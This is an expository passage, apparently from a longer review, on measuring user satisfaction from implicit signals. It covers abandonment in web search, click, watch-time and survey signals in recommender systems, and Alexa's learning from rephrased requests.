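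One of their cases shows how the next query can help identify a failed search. A user searched for "greenfield, mn accident", clicked a result and stayed on it for 36 seconds, which counts as a success by the usual 30-second standard. The user then searched for "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota". The article they had opened was about an accident in 2010. Their second search came one day after a different accident in 2012, which did not appear in the first query's top 20 results.

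The five-minute rule also fails in some cases. Someone looking up the heights of several celebrities will type "how tall is" repeatedly within a short time. If the search engine shows each answer at the top of the page, the user has no reason to click, so every signal points to failure even though every query succeeded. To recognize such a case, software has to examine what changed between the queries. Replacing one name with another starts a new question, but replacing "la" with "Louisiana" clarifies the same one.

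*Struggling or Exploring?* (2014), by Hassan, White, Dumais and Wang, examines long search sessions. Hwang and colleagues cite it for the point that a long stay on a results page can mean the user is either reading an answer or having difficulty. Which is more likely depends on whether they scroll and whether they reformulate afterwards. A rule for recognizing failed searches therefore has to combine timing, changes to the query and what the user did with the first results.

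### Telling good abandonment from bad

If the user neither clicks nor searches again, most of these clues are missing. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) estimated how often such users had found what they needed. According to *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016), the 2009 study found that 36% of abandoned mobile queries in the United States were probably good abandonments, compared with 14.3% on desktop computers.

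Williams and colleagues tried to identify good abandonments from what people did on their phone screens. They gave 60 participants five small tasks, such as converting a measurement or finding a recent sports score, and asked them to rate their satisfaction after each one. Participants rated 194 of the 274 tasks 4 or 5 out of 5, and the researchers counted these as satisfying.

Participants rated their satisfaction with whole tasks, but the researchers needed a label for each query. If a participant was satisfied with the task, the researchers labelled the last query a success and all earlier ones failures. If not, they labelled every query a failure. This is reasonable for simple questions. But it assumes that people who search again were dissatisfied with the previous results, so the labels can't be used to test whether reformulation indicates dissatisfaction.

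A second set of labels came from paid online workers, who judged whether the user had been satisfied in each of 3,895 abandoned queries from the logs of a digital assistant. For each query, the workers saw a screenshot of the results and the previous and next queries. The first two workers agreed on 73% of the queries. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the kappa statistic for more than two raters, was 0.46, which the researchers take as a sign that the task was difficult.

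For each answer box on the results page, the software estimated how long the user had spent reading it:

reading time = Σ (seconds × share of the visible screen that the answer filled),

where the sum runs over every position to which the user scrolled. An answer that filled half the screen for six seconds would thus count as three seconds of reading. Williams and colleagues combined this with measures of swiping and with information about the queries in a model that separated good from bad abandonments with an accuracy of 75%. That was significantly better than using the queries and the session alone.

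No single gesture was very informative. People who swiped more tended to be less satisfied, but no correlation for swiping was stronger than −0.15. Reading time for the first answer had a correlation of 0.04 with the satisfaction labels given by the workers and no significant correlation with those given by the participants. Total time on the results page was not significantly correlated with either set of labels.

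On desktop computers, mouse movements provide similar clues. *Query Abandonment Prediction with Recurrent Neural Models of Mouse Cursor Movements* (Brückner, Arapakis and Leiva, 2020) analysed 107 abandoned searches on Yahoo. The users themselves reported whether they had noticed the information box beside the results and how useful they found it. The researchers counted an abandonment as good if the user had noticed the box and rated it 4 or 5 out of 5, and bad otherwise. This gave 77 good and 30 bad abandonments. The label is narrower than satisfaction, because a search would count as a bad abandonment if the user ignored the box but read the answer elsewhere on the page.

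The best model reached an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen good abandonment higher than a randomly chosen bad one. Simpler models with ten hand-picked measurements, such as time on the page and scrolling, reached 0.60 and 0.61, which is practically the same given the small sample. Brückner and colleagues tested 36 versions of their approach and reported the best, so the 0.63 may be slightly too high. As on phones, the time users spent on the page hardly differed between good and bad abandonments.

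### Judging whole sessions from video

Hwang and colleagues, at Microsoft, used a much larger sample and gave their judges more information. Trained judges watched video recordings of entire search sessions and also examined the sequence of queries, the clicks and the time users spent on each page. Every query and every session received at least two judgments. The 6,904 queries discussed earlier came from 3,216 sessions, and the judges considered 85.3% of the sessions successful.

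The researchers used these labels to build a measure called Session Success Rate (SSR), which runs on ordinary logs without any video. It first decides whether each query succeeded, with different criteria for clicked and abandoned queries. A click counts in favour of success if the user stayed on the page they opened, had scanned little of the results page and did not reformulate in a way that suggests a struggle. An abandonment counts in favour of success if the user spent meaningful time on the results page, did not scroll down at once or scan deep into the results, and did not struggle afterwards. The score for a session s is the average over its n queries,

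SSR(s) = (ŷ₁ + ŷ₂ + … + ŷₙ) / n,

where ŷ is 1 for a predicted success and 0 for a predicted failure. A user who fails twice and then finds the answer gets a score of 1/3. Hwang and colleagues also tried counting such a session as a full success because one query, or the last one, had succeeded, but the average agreed better with the judges.

The model was tested on sessions that had not been used to build it. The table compares it with simpler rules. Two of these rules treat every abandonment as a failure, and their figures can be calculated from the published counts.

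| Rule or model | Queries | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query is a success | All 6,904 | 82.4% | 0.50 |
| Every click is a success, every abandonment a failure | All 6,904 | 80.7% | 0.78 |
| SSR's query model | All 6,904 | 81.0% | 0.75 |
| Every abandonment is a failure | 1,895 abandoned | 46.8% | 0.50 |
| Earlier rule for abandoned queries | 1,895 abandoned | 45% | 0.45 |
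| SSR's criteria for abandoned queries | 1,895 abandoned | 68% | 0.68 |

Over all queries, the crude rule based on clicks alone has slightly higher balanced accuracy than SSR. Hwang and colleagues do not consider it a suitable comparison, because it treats all abandonments alike and they wanted to tell successful ones from failures. The distinction matters when a search engine changes. Suppose it adds a generated answer at the top of the page, and 10 of every 100 users now read the answer and leave, just as satisfied as when they used to click a good result. Under the crude rule, measured satisfaction would fall by ten percentage points.

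SSR's main contribution is therefore its accuracy of 0.68 on abandoned queries, where the earlier rule scored 0.45, worse than random guessing. But SSR still misjudged about 600 of the 1,895 abandonments, so it is better suited to comparing large groups of users than to labelling individual answers for training.

The judges inferred success from what they saw and did not ask the users. They could see much of the behaviour the model uses, including clicks and time on the page. If the judges and the model both wrongly treat heavy scrolling as a sign of trouble, for example, they will agree and both be wrong. The size of this error is unknown for web search. For the recipe and DIY assistants described earlier, outside annotators matched the users' own ratings only 61% of the time.

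### Testing the measure in live experiments

Hwang and colleagues next checked whether SSR would lead to the right conclusions in A/B tests. They chose 12 past experiments that had significantly changed the number of sessions per user, a measure of how often people come back, and looked at whether SSR had moved in the same direction.

| Type of change | Agreed | Inconclusive | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
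| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as wider interface or advertising changes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All 12 experiments | 7 | 4 | 1 |

If SSR had moved at random in the eight experiments with a clear result, the chance of at least seven agreeing would have been 3.5%. The evidence is much better for ranking changes than for other changes, where SSR agreed only once in five. The comparison is also between two implicit signals. People may return because they like a search engine, but someone who returns an hour later to finish a failed search also adds a session.

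In two ranking experiments, SSR changed how the team interpreted the older click measures. One new ranking increased clicks, but by SSR's estimate, good abandonments fell and there was no significant improvement overall. In the other experiment, click measures got worse, but SSR's estimate of good abandonments rose and there was no contrary sign in longer-term engagement. Both times, the team decided to investigate further instead of launching or rejecting the change right away. Whether the click measures were misleading depends on SSR's estimate of good abandonment, which is right about two-thirds of the time.

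Across about 4,000 other experiments, SSR gave a statistically significant result roughly 2.5 times as often as sessions per user, which allowed Microsoft to test changes on fewer users. But Hwang and colleagues report no judgments of whether users in these experiments were better off, so the higher rate doesn't show that SSR was right more often.

### When the page changes

Judged sessions show how well a signal tracks success on the pages that users saw at the time. A new design can change behaviour without changing satisfaction. For example, a larger answer box may push the results down and make users scroll more. Hwang and colleagues therefore use other measures instead of SSR in experiments that affect whether its inputs can be recorded.

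A reformulation rule can run into the same problem, as in a study of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied a box that asks users what they mean, for example "What version of Windows are you looking for?", and offers answers to click. Following Hassan and colleagues, they counted brief clicks and similar queries within a short time as signs of dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the box than for Bing as a whole. They warn that this comparison is not fully representative, because Bing shows the box for only some queries.

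The box also affects the signal directly, since clicking an answer submits a new query. In 7.3% of interactions, users clicked more than one answer, which Zamani and colleagues take to mean that many of them wanted to explore several possibilities. A rule that counts similar queries in quick succession as failures could misclassify these clicks as repeated dissatisfaction.

The same problem arises if a team optimizes for SSR. It might write better answers, or it might only rearrange the page so that dissatisfied users scroll less before they leave. The original judgments can't show which happened, so someone would have to judge sessions on the new page. Hwang and colleagues recommend repeating these reviews periodically. Microsoft uses SSR alongside its established measures.

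## Recommender systems that learn from clicks, skips and watch time

A judge can compare search results with the query the user typed, but people who open a video app or switch on the television usually request nothing in particular. A recommender system therefore has to infer their tastes from their earlier choices. Unless somebody asks the users, its developers can check those inferences only against later choices.

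### Separating preference from confidence

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for a digital television service that recorded what people watched but collected no ratings. Someone who watched a show may have disliked it or slept through it, and someone who didn't watch it may never have heard of it. The model still needs data on unwatched shows, because if it were trained only on watched ones, it would learn that everyone likes every show.

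Hu and colleagues therefore turned each observation into two numbers. Let r be the number of times user u watched show i, so that 0.7 means 70% of one broadcast. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence c measures how much weight that guess deserves:

c = 1 + αr,

where α = 40 worked well in their experiments. An unwatched show thus counts as a dislike, but with the lowest possible confidence.

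The model gives each user a list of numbers x (their tastes) and each show a list y (its characteristics), and predicts a preference by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training looks for the lists that minimize

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²),

where the first sum runs over every pair of a user and a show, including the unwatched ones. The second part keeps the numbers small, so that the model doesn't just memorize the log. The computer holds the shows' lists fixed while it solves for the users' lists, then does the reverse, and repeats this about ten times.

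A small example shows why the confidence matters. Suppose each list has only one number, and eleven similar cooking shows all have y = 1. Anna watched one of them three times and never watched the other ten. The first show has p = 1 and c = 121, and each of the others has p = 0 and c = 1. If we ignore λ, the best value of x is the weighted average of the preferences, 121/(121 + 10) = 0.92, so the model recommends more cooking shows. Without the weights, x would be 1/11 = 0.09, and the model would predict that Anna has little interest in cooking shows because of ten that she may never have noticed.

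The data covered four weeks of viewing on about 300,000 set-top boxes. About 17,000 shows aired during those weeks, and the average box tuned in to fewer than 1% of them. The model ranked all the shows for each box, and Hu and colleagues checked how high it ranked the ones watched the following week. They left out shows that the box had already played during the four weeks, because those are easy to predict.

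| Method | Average position of the shows people watched (0% is the top of the list) |
|---|---|
| Random order | 50% |
| Most popular shows first | 16.46% |
| Model fitted directly to the amount of viewing, r | 13.40% |
| Shows similar to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Model fitted to preference p, without confidence | 10.49% |
| Model with preference and confidence | 8.56% |

Of the personalized methods, the one that treated the amount of viewing as a degree of liking performed worst. Hu and colleagues explain that someone may watch their favourite film once and a series they merely like every week. Repeated viewing makes it more certain that the person likes the series, but it doesn't show that they like it more than the film.

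Watch time also depends on things other than whether the viewer likes a show. If a television stays on one channel for hours, the viewer probably chose the first show but may have left the room since. Hu and colleagues therefore treated changing the channel as stronger evidence of a choice than staying on it, and gave later shows less weight. The third show after a channel change counted for half its usual weight, and the fifth for about 2%. Predictions were hardly better for heavy viewers than for most others, possibly because several people with different tastes shared those televisions.

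The test measured how well the model predicted what people watched, which is a weaker standard than whether they enjoyed it. Hu and colleagues add that a recommender should find shows people would otherwise have missed, and say they see no way to evaluate this without in-depth user studies and surveys.

### Pairwise ranking and its assumption

A recommender only needs to put items in the right order, so its training can use comparisons instead of estimating each preference separately. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, describe the best-known method of this kind, Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which dates from 2009. As *Implicit Feedback Deep Collaborative Filtering Product Recommendation System* (2020) explains, the training data consist of triplets: a user, an item i that the user has clicked, bought or watched, and an item j drawn at random from all the others. The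 model gives the two items scores sᵢ and sⱼ, and the loss for the triplet is

−log σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) is the modelled probability that the user prefers i, which is the choice formula from earlier with two options and β = 1. If sᵢ = 2 and sⱼ = 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training raises sᵢ and lowers sⱼ, most strongly when the model scored j above i.

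Rendle and colleagues found that this training ranked items better than the standard techniques for two common kinds of recommender. But the comparisons make a strong assumption about items the user has not interacted with. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) defines all of them as negative, even those the user has never seen. The rule Joachims and colleagues used for search results was more careful, since it compared only results the user had probably looked at.

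The resulting errors are systematic. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, and 30% of the people who see either one watch it. If the system has shown video A to 1,000 people and video B to 10 others, then 300 people have watched A but not B, and 3 have watched B but not A. Counting each of these as a preference for the watched video favours A by 300 to 3, although nobody has chosen between the two. A model trained on these comparisons will rank A higher and show it to more people, so the next log will contain even more comparisons in A's favour.

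Hu and colleagues' method has a milder form of the same problem, because it gives every unwatched show the same low confidence. They suggest the confidence could depend on availability. Not watching a show on an obscure channel, or one that aired at the same time as the viewer's favourite, is weaker evidence of dislike than not watching a show the viewer could easily have watched.

### Correcting for what users noticed

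Aslanyan and Porwal (2018), in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank in eCommerce Search*, distinguish presentation bias, which arises because users can click only on what the system shows them, from position bias, which arises because users are more likely to click on items near the top. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) provides a theoretical basis for correcting such biases by giving more weight to clicks on items that users were less likely to notice.

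The probability that a user notices an item is its propensity. If the item has been displayed n times, the estimate of its appeal is

appeal = (1/n) Σ clickₖ / propensityₖ,

where clickₖ is 1 if the user clicked on display k and 0 otherwise. "Appeal" here means the chance that someone who notices the item will click it. The method works because a click requires both noticing and appeal. An item with appeal a and propensity q receives a click with probability qa, and dividing by q leaves a on average.

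Suppose a page with two positions is shown 1,000 times. Users notice the first position 90% of the time and the second 30%.

| | Item A, first position | Item B, second position |
|---|---|---|
| True appeal | 20% | 40% |
| Propensity | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Expected clicks | 180 | 120 |
| Clicks divided by propensity | 200 | 400 |
| Estimated appeal | 20% | 40% |

A ranks higher on raw clicks, but B correctly ranks higher once the clicks are weighted. In training, the developer applies the same weights to the loss, so a click in the second position counts three times as much as one in the first.

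The correction works only if the propensities are known and above zero. If the developer wrongly believed that users notice the second position 60% of the time, the estimate for B would be 120/0.6 = 200 clicks, and the two items would look equally good. A developer can estimate propensities by showing the same item in both positions. Item A would receive 180 clicks in the first position and 60 in the second, so users are three times as likely to notice the first, and this ratio is all that ranking requires. Aslanyan and Porwal trained a ranking model for eBay's search engine with estimated propensities, and it clearly outperformed an uncorrected model, though the comparison used only past data.

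An item that nobody could have noticed has a propensity of zero, so the log contains no clicks on it to weight. The system must sometimes show such items to learn about them. Very small propensities also make estimates imprecise, because a few clicks then get very large weights. In the example, the estimate for B has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. If users noticed B only 1% of the time, the standard error would be 20 points, which makes an estimate of 40% nearly useless.

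Weighting also doesn't make a click evidence of a preference. If 40% of readers click a misleading headline and then regret it, its estimated appeal will be 40%, which is accurate only as a prediction of clicks. Trust bias, the Cornell students' tendency to favour the first search result, causes a related error. The students looked at the first two results about equally often, so weights based on where people look would not remove the extra clicks on the first.

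### Why long videos collect more seconds

Watch time can reveal regretted clicks, since a viewer who feels misled can leave early, but it also depends heavily on the length of the video. Someone who watches a 15-second clip to the end contributes 15 seconds, while someone who gives up on a ten-minute video after one minute contributes 60. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) points out that a system built to increase watch time will therefore favour long videos.

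Zhan and colleagues treat duration as a confounder that influences both which videos the system shows and how long people watch them. They want to remove the first effect, which distorts the training data, and keep the second, because a longer video really can hold a viewer for longer.

The correction uses quantiles to compare each view with other views of videos of similar length. The invented figures below show how this differs from simpler measures.

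| View | Seconds watched | Share of the video watched | Share of comparable views that ended sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-second clip | 14 | 93% | 60% |
| Ten-minute video, first viewer | 60 | 10% | 75% |
| Ten-minute video, second viewer | 20 | 3% | 30% |

Both views of the long video rank above the clip by seconds watched but below it by share watched, because short videos are easier to finish. The quantile ranks the clip between them, because the first viewer stayed longer than most people do with a ten-minute video and the second left sooner than most. A model can learn to predict the quantile and then convert it back to seconds for a given video. For example, a prediction that someone will stay longer than 75% of viewers of ten-minute videos converts to 60 seconds.

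Zhan and colleagues report that the method substantially increased video consumption in live tests on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The tests show that they predicted watch time better, as they intended, but not that people enjoyed the videos more. A viewer who needs one fact from a ten-minute repair video may find it after 20 seconds and leave satisfied, but that view would count against the video in every column of the table. Researchers are still refining these corrections, most recently in *DADF* (2026).

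### Skips and dislikes as negative signals

Unlike a missing click, a skip shows that the user encountered the item. Skips therefore avoid the main weakness of randomly drawn negatives, which is that the user may never have seen them. But a skip is weak evidence of a lasting dislike, because the user may have seen the video before or wanted something else at that moment.

Skips are also so common that they can obscure positive feedback. *Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a study with the online retailer JD.com, warns that positive feedback "could be buried by negative one". A model can then be right most of the time by predicting a skip for every item, so developers have to balance the two kinds of feedback, for example by giving each purchase more weight.

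Pressing a dislike button is a form of explicit feedback, and people who do it expect to see fewer items like the one they disliked. A system's responsiveness is how far it meets this expectation. Wang, Halpern and colleagues addressed responsiveness in a 2023 paper on learning from negative feedback, which *Negative Feedback for Music Personalization* (2024) cites. A fair test of responsiveness gives the system two copies of the same user history, one with the dislike and one without, and compares how many similar items it recommends for each. Comparing recommendations before and after a dislike isn't enough, because they might have changed anyway.

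A platform can also ask users directly about unpleasant videos. *USM* (2024) describes a model trained on such survey answers. After its launch, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes fell by 2.57%, and the rate of survey responses in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%. Because the survey answers also improved, the drop in dislikes is less likely to mean that users had simply stopped using the button.

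### What Twitter users said about their timelines

The corrections above make it easier to predict what people will do, but people may not want what the predictions select. The most detailed public evidence on this comes from *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), which studied Twitter's ranking algorithm. The algorithm chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

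In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform for paid studies. A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for each person. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. They also described the emotions each tweet's author expressed, their own emotions and, for political tweets, their feelings about the other political side.

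The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much the answers vary). All the differences were statistically significant.

| Participants' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| "I want to see tweets like this", all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| "I want to see tweets like this", political tweets | −0.18 SD |
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
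| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 SD |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 SD |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 SD |
| Reader feels better about the other political side | −0.17 SD |

A difference of 0.06 SD is very small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random algorithmic tweet would be rated above a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. Usage therefore indicated a clear preference for the algorithm, while participants' answers indicated almost no preference overall and a preference for the chronological timeline when it came to political tweets.

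This gap fits the model of impulsive use described earlier, but it doesn't prove that the answers are right and the behaviour wrong. People may tell a researcher that they want less angry politics because that answer sounds better. Milli and colleagues note that economists often trust behaviour more than statements for such reasons. The results also don't show that engagement is worthless as a signal, because the chronological tweets came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, and such a selection is harder to improve on than a random one.

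The researchers also tried ranking by what people said they wanted. From the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated, they selected the ten that participant had rated highest. These contained less anger and less partisan content than the algorithm's selection, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets by political opponents and fewer that were hostile to the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People can want one-sided content on reflection too, so asking them replaces one bias with another. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility a great deal without increasing one-sided content.

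The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling past the boring ones, and they may have grown tired. The study compared the two timelines at a single point in time, so it did not capture how an algorithm gradually influences what people post and whom they follow.

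Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026), a newer comparison of feeds on the social network Bluesky, reports that ranking by engagement amplified toxic political posts. Chronological feeds and a redesigned feed called "diversified extremity" showed users less contentious content while keeping the experience positive. Higher engagement alone is therefore a poor reason to rank by engagement on a platform that can offer such feeds.

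### Training on satisfaction surveys

Researchers can pay people to rate 20 tweets in a row, but a platform has to interrupt its users to ask them anything. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), which describes an academic news service, says surveys are valuable because they can reach readers who leave little other data. However, it reports that very few people answered the service's weekly surveys.

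The best-documented attempt to train on survey answers is Kuaishou's, reported in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appeared below the video, and viewers could answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it respond. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training the behavioural data would overwhelm the survey answers.

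To prevent this, Li and colleagues divide the model into two branches. The main branch learns from behaviour with the pairwise loss described above, and its scores determine what users see. The second branch learns only from the survey, by ranking videos with better answers above videos with worse ones. It has a small set of weights of its own, and its training can't change the weights of the main branch. A third loss, based on DPO, then moves the main branch towards the order that the survey answers imply, with the second branch as its reference. The full loss is the sum

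L = L(behaviour) + λ₁ L(survey) + λ₂ L(DPO),

where λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the survey counts. All parts keep learning from new data while the system is running.

Li and colleagues tested the new system for seven days in two parts of the platform, on 5.1% of the main traffic.

| Change against the existing system | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
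| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The survey results and the behaviour improved together, which suggests that this platform could raise satisfaction without losing watch time. But the effects are small, and a week is too short to show whether they last. The model was also trained to improve the survey answers, so they aren't an independent check, and they come from the few people who respond.

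The timing of the question also matters. Viewers see it only after watching seven seconds or half of the video, so that they have something to judge. People who skip a video immediately are therefore rarely asked. Li and colleagues found that satisfied viewers showed more positive behaviour towards the video than they usually did, and dissatisfied viewers showed less. This is evidence that behaviour tracks satisfaction on average, but it is of little use for interpreting the quickest skips.

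Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asks viewers how well a video matches their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the matches identified by the company's earlier rules for inferring interests. A small model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. It also found 66.1% of the videos that viewers considered a match, up from 45.4%.

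In an A/B test of Meta's new model with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These are the company's own figures, and the announcement gives no margins of error. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions of user behaviour, so part of the improvement may come from interpreting the same behaviour better, by learning from survey answers which combinations of signals indicate real interest.

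The choice of question affects what such a model learns. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, compared three questions in 18 countries, with between 58,872 and 76,263 answers to each. The first asked whether the video matched the user's interests, the second whether it was worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Answers to the third question had a correlation of 0.58 with answers to the first and 0.63 with answers to the second. The questions are clearly related, but systems trained on different ones would not make quite the same recommendations.

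Bakhshi and colleagues avoided the gap in Kuaishou's survey by asking users about randomly chosen videos, including both watched and skipped ones. To correct for people who don't respond, they estimated each user's probability of answering and gave more weight to answers from users who were less likely to respond. They cite Schnabel and colleagues' 2016 work and the search ranking research for this approach, which uses the same idea as weighting clicks by the chance that the user noticed the item. It can correct only for differences that the platform has recorded, such as age, region and activity. If annoyed users are less likely to answer than contented users with the same profile, the results will still be too positive.

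They preferred the question about returning because it best predicted whether users came back the next day. A survey question chosen for predicting behaviour is less useful for finding cases where people return to something they would rather use less. Two later studies, *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) and *DrEM* (2026), rely on behaviour in a similar way. Both build on Kuaishou's survey-trained system and report further small gains in what they call user satisfaction metrics, which include retention, viewing and comments.

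## Voice assistants that learn from rephrased requests

People tell a voice assistant what they want, as in "call James", whereas people who open a video app rarely do. Such requests are short, and usually only one action is right. If the assistant gets it wrong, many users repeat the request more clearly within seconds, and the second attempt shows what the first one meant. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a user who wants to hear the band Imagine Dragons. Amazon's assistant Alexa mishears the request as "play maj and dragons" and replies that it can't find the artist. The user then pronounces the name more carefully, and Alexa gets it right.

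In a voice assistant, speech recognition converts a request to text, language understanding interprets the text, for example as "play music, artist: Imagine Dragons", and another program carries out the request. Any of these steps can fail, and users also make mistakes, such as getting a song title wrong. All of these problems lead to rephrasing, so a rephrased request doesn't show by itself which part of the system needs fixing.

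### From a failed request to a corrected label

Park and colleagues, who also work on Alexa, use rephrased requests to retrain the language-understanding step. One tool first identifies which requests failed. Besides the behaviour listed earlier, such as cancelling or talking over the reply, it can check for frustrated language, whether the user confirms an action, and signs from the assistant itself, such as an error message, a long delay or low confidence in its interpretation. A second tool checks whether a request rephrases an earlier one. Both tools have F1 scores above 0.70. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the tool finds. A perfect score is 1, so both tools make a fair number of mistakes.

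Annotators who examined 1,000 failures attributed only 14.3% to language understanding, 29.8% to speech recognition, and 24.8% to bad responses to requests that Alexa had understood correctly. Park and colleagues therefore train a model to predict failures using only the information available to the language-understanding step. Retraining that step on a failure is unlikely to help if the failure can't be predicted from this information. Keeping only the predictable failures reduced the set from more than a million to about 300,000 and raised the share of language-understanding errors to 39.0%. The share of speech-recognition errors hardly changed (29.1%), possibly because Alexa consistently misrecognizes some phrases in the same way.

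Park and colleagues take the corrections from pairs of requests in the same session. If the first request fails and a rephrased version succeeds, they assume that the interpretation of the second was also right for the first. In one of their examples, a user asks about the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa replies that there are no missions near Long Beach. The user then asks for the weather in San Diego, where Mission Beach is, and gets a forecast. Alexa should therefore have treated the first request as a question about the weather.

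Another model used more than eight million such pairs to learn to choose the right interpretation of a failed request from a short list that Alexa had already generated. It can also correct requests that the user never rephrased. Annotators compared 1,000 of its corrected labels with the original interpretations and found 399 better and 77 worse. They saw no clear difference in 365 cases and could not judge the other 159.

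Park and colleagues then trained a new version of Alexa's language understanding, with the corrected labels making up about 3% of the training data. The old and new versions ranked the possible interpretations identically for over 99% of requests. Annotators judged 2,000 of the requests on which they differed, and preferred the new version in 367 cases and the old one in 196. This is a net gain on 8.5% of the judged requests, which corresponds to fewer than one in a thousand of all requests. For an assistant that handles tens of millions of requests a week, that could still mean thousands of better interpretations weekly.

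An A/B test on about 20 kinds of request gave a more impressive result. Among requests that the two versions interpreted differently, the failure rate fell from 72.9% to 42.2%. But the same software counted these failures and selected the failures used for training, so the measured improvement may be larger than the one users experienced. The test also covered a different set of requests from the one the annotators judged.

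### Chains of rephrased requests

Ponnusamy and colleagues rewrite the request before it reaches the language-understanding step, which they leave unchanged. They start with three months of logs from millions of customers. Two successive requests to the same device belong to the same session if they are no more than 45 seconds apart. They represent each session as a chain of interpretations that ends in success or failure. A session counts as a failure if the user's last word is "stop" or something similar, or if Alexa couldn't handle the last request and the user gave up. Otherwise, it counts as a success.

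Together, the chains form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next step depends only on the current one. The probabilities come from counts. If 40 of 100 people who made request A then made request B, the probability of that step is 0.4. The table shows an invented example.

| Current request | Next: "magic dragons" | Next: "imagine dragons" | Next: "pop music" | Success | Failure |
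|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "maj and dragons" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "magic dragons" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| "imagine dragons" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "pop music" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For an original request s, the model gives each possible replacement t the score

score(t) = N(s, t) · P(success | t), with N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹.

Q contains the probabilities of moving from one request to another, and I is the identity matrix. N(s, t) is the average number of times that users who start with s make request t, over chains of any length. The score is therefore the probability that someone who starts with s eventually succeeds with t.

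In the example, users who start with "maj and dragons" reach "imagine dragons" directly with a probability of 0.4 and through "magic dragons" with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, for a total of 0.5. "Imagine dragons" succeeds with a probability of 0.8, so its score is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. "Pop music" succeeds more often, with a probability of 0.9, but users reach it with a probability of only 0.14, so its score is 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.126. The original request never succeeds and scores 0. The system will therefore replace "maj and dragons" with "imagine dragons".

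Without the replacement, 47% of these users would eventually fail. The replacement would let 80% succeed on the first attempt, provided that those who used to give up wanted the same thing as those who persisted. This assumption can't be confirmed from the log, because people who give up don't reveal what they wanted.

The method goes wrong if most people respond to a failure by asking for something else. If 10% of users moved from "maj and dragons" to "imagine dragons" and 40% to "pop music", the scores would be 0.16 and 0.396, and Alexa would play pop music to everyone who asked for the band. Ponnusamy and colleagues found errors of this kind, such as the system replacing a request for "carter five" by Lil Wayne with one for "carter four". They think this can happen if a request fails for a while and users settle for something similar. To limit the damage, the system blocks replacements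 that fail significantly more often than the original request.

Annotators checked 5,679 of the Markov model's replacements and judged 93.4% of them accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed and successful requests scored 55.2%. The comparison favours the Markov model, because the test included only requests that it had rewritten. But the Markov model also has a real advantage over the network, since it accounts for how often users make each step and can leave a request alone if it usually succeeds.

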